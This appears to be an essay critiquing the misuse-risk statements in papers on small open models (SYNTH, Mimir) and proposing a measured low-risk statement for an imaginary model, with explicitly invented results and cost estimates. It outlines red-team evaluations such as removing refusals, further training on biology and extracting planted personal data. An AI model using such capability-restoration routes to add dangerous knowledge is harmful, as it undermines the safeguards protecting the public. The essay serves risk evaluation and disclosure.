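*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of training text. Language models wrote it from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles and some other material. The researchers trained four models on it. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.05 billion of its 13.2 billion parameters for each token.

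In its NeurIPS checklist, the paper answers "Yes" to the question on broader impacts but says it doesn't discuss negative effects in detail. It answers "N/A" on safeguards because the models "pose limited dual-use risk". Both answers give the same two reasons: the models have at most 1.05 billion active parameters, and the data come from openly licensed encyclopaedic sources.

The active count is a poor basis for a claim about knowledge, since the total is usually a better guide to what a mixture-of-experts model can recall. The paper's own results show how misleading it can be. The researchers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles and checked each stated fact against the article. This table gives the average share of facts that the articles supported:

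| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, largest | 13.2 billion | 1.05 billion | 50 billion | 46.3% |
| SYNTH, 600M | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 158 billion | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 2 trillion | 38.3% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion | 1 billion | 5.1 trillion | 33.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 29.5% |

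The SYNTH models had an advantage because the questions covered articles that the researchers had used to make the models' training text. The largest SYNTH model's knowledge is good but narrow. It declined to answer 67% of the time on 600 subjects from outside that set, compared with 20% on the original subjects.

That narrowness is a much better argument for low risk than the number of active parameters. Nearly all of the model's factual knowledge comes from a list of articles that anyone can read, so its developers could search the list for dangerous topics and report what they found. A sensible place to start would be the 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry that they added to fill gaps.

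The researchers cite safety scores from a separate model that rates training text. SYNTH scored about as well as Wikipedia. But these scores don't measure dangerous knowledge, and an accurate article about a poison could plausibly score well.

The paper also shows that someone can extend the models' knowledge with little computation. The researchers trained the 600-million-parameter model on another 460 million tokens, generated from Wikipedia articles and technical standards on telecommunications. Its score on telecommunications questions rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. At the speed of the original training, this would take about two and a half hours on a single data-centre processor, plus roughly 35 hours to generate the text. In another experiment, they taught the same model to use tools by training it on 1.5 billion more tokens.

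Someone with suitable texts could try to add knowledge of a dangerous subject in the same way. The result might not be as good, because laboratory know-how is harder to obtain than telecommunications standards. But the encyclopaedic data limit only the knowledge in the released model, not what someone could add later.

### The best defence of both papers

Both papers are probably right that the risk is low, because an attacker would have little reason to choose their new models for most tasks. Anyone who can run Mimir can probably also run a compressed version of Qwen 3.5 9B, which knows more and is better at programming. The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 45% on NuclearQA, a test of nuclear knowledge, while the older Qwen3-0.6B scored 53%.

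Neither group claims that its models have dangerous skills, and the NeurIPS guidance doesn't require safeguards unless the risk is high. OpenAI was prepared to assume that an attacker might spend a million dollars, but it would be unreasonable to expect a university group to spend that much attacking its own model.

But this defence depends on comparisons that neither risk statement makes. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues could have written that an existing model of a similar practical size is better than theirs at maths, programming and exam questions. The SYNTH researchers could have cited the nuclear test and the computer-security tests they also ran. Both groups already had these results, so a stronger statement would have required no new tests.

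### A low-risk statement with measurements

A memory-equipped model needs a little more. Suppose a university laboratory wants to publish Heron, an imaginary model with 1 billion parameters that are always loaded and a memory bank of 12 billion. It fetches 100 million of them for each question. The laboratory compares Heron with an existing open model that has 9 billion parameters and runs on the same laptop. All the results here are invented:

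| Line of the statement | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of memory | 800 biology questions from WMDP, with refusals removed | 46% without the bank, 52% with it |
| Best score with tools | The same questions with the bank, web search and further training on biology | 61%; existing model with search alone, 78% |
| Usable advice | Biologists grade 100 longer answers from each model | 9 usable; existing model, 35 |
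| Fraud | 300 readers judge one message from each model | 62% find Heron's believable; existing model, 64% |
| Personal data | Attempts to extract 500 made-up people, planted once each in the training data | None recovered |

The statement could then read:

> We are releasing a model with 1 billion parameters that are always loaded and a memory bank of 12 billion parameters. We think the release adds little to the risk of biological weapons. After we removed its refusals, trained it further on biology and gave it web search, our model answered 61% of 800 related questions correctly. An existing model that runs on the same laptop answered 78% with web search alone. Biologists found 9 of our model's 100 longer answers usable, compared with 35 from the existing model. Readers found fraudulent messages from the two models about equally believable. We could not extract details about any of the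 500 made-up people who each appeared once in our training data. We did not test cyberattacks, memory banks made by others or our method in larger models. We will repeat these tests before releasing a larger bank.

The weapons claim is about marginal risk. Heron's score of 61% doesn't show inability, since it still gets almost half of the questions right after a correction for guessing. The 17-point gap is convincing because, with 800 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four or five points. The biologists' grades matter more, since an attacker needs usable instructions.

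The other results are less certain. With 300 readers, the fraud test could miss a difference of several points, and it can't measure how many people would send such messages. Recovering none of 500 made-up people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, because an event that never occurs in n trials probably has a rate below 3/n. If the training data contained details of a million people, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 of them could be recovered.

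The laboratory should also decide before testing what result would change its plans. Otherwise, it might be tempted to find a reason to call any result low-risk. If the bank and search had raised Heron's score to 85%, for example, the laboratory could publish the small model alone, or remove part of the bank and test again.

### What the tests would cost

Computing would be a small part of the cost. The SYNTH researchers used 71 of their 16,044 processor-hours for evaluation. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to restore dangerous knowledge took about 34 processor-hours, and Heron is much smaller than their model. The table assumes $3 per processor-hour, $100 an hour for biologists and $4 per reader:

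| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running all the tests | 30 processor-hours | $90 |
| Five attempts at further training | 170 processor-hours | $510 |
| Two biologists, each grading 200 answers | 40 hours in total | $4,000 |
| Readers for the fraud test | 300 people | $1,200 |
| Total | | $5,800 |

Preparing the tests might also take a researcher about a month, which would probably cost more than everything in the table. Heron's tests would use 200 processor-hours, between 2.5% and 5% of the processor time used to train the first version of Mimir. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues report about 8,000 processor-hours for that training, although eight processors running for just under three weeks comes to about 4,000.

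A laboratory can add made-up people to the training data with almost no effort before training, but adding them later means training the model again. The WMDP questions are public, but more realistic tests are often private, so a small laboratory would need help from an organisation that already has them. It would also have to keep the retrained model private, as OpenAI did with its own.

A laboratory that can't afford all this could start with the multiple-choice questions. Testing the model without its memory bank, with the bank and with web search would take about a day and cost less than $100 in computing. The result would show whether the bank had made the model more knowledgeable about the subject than models people can already download, but not whether anyone could use it to build a weapon.
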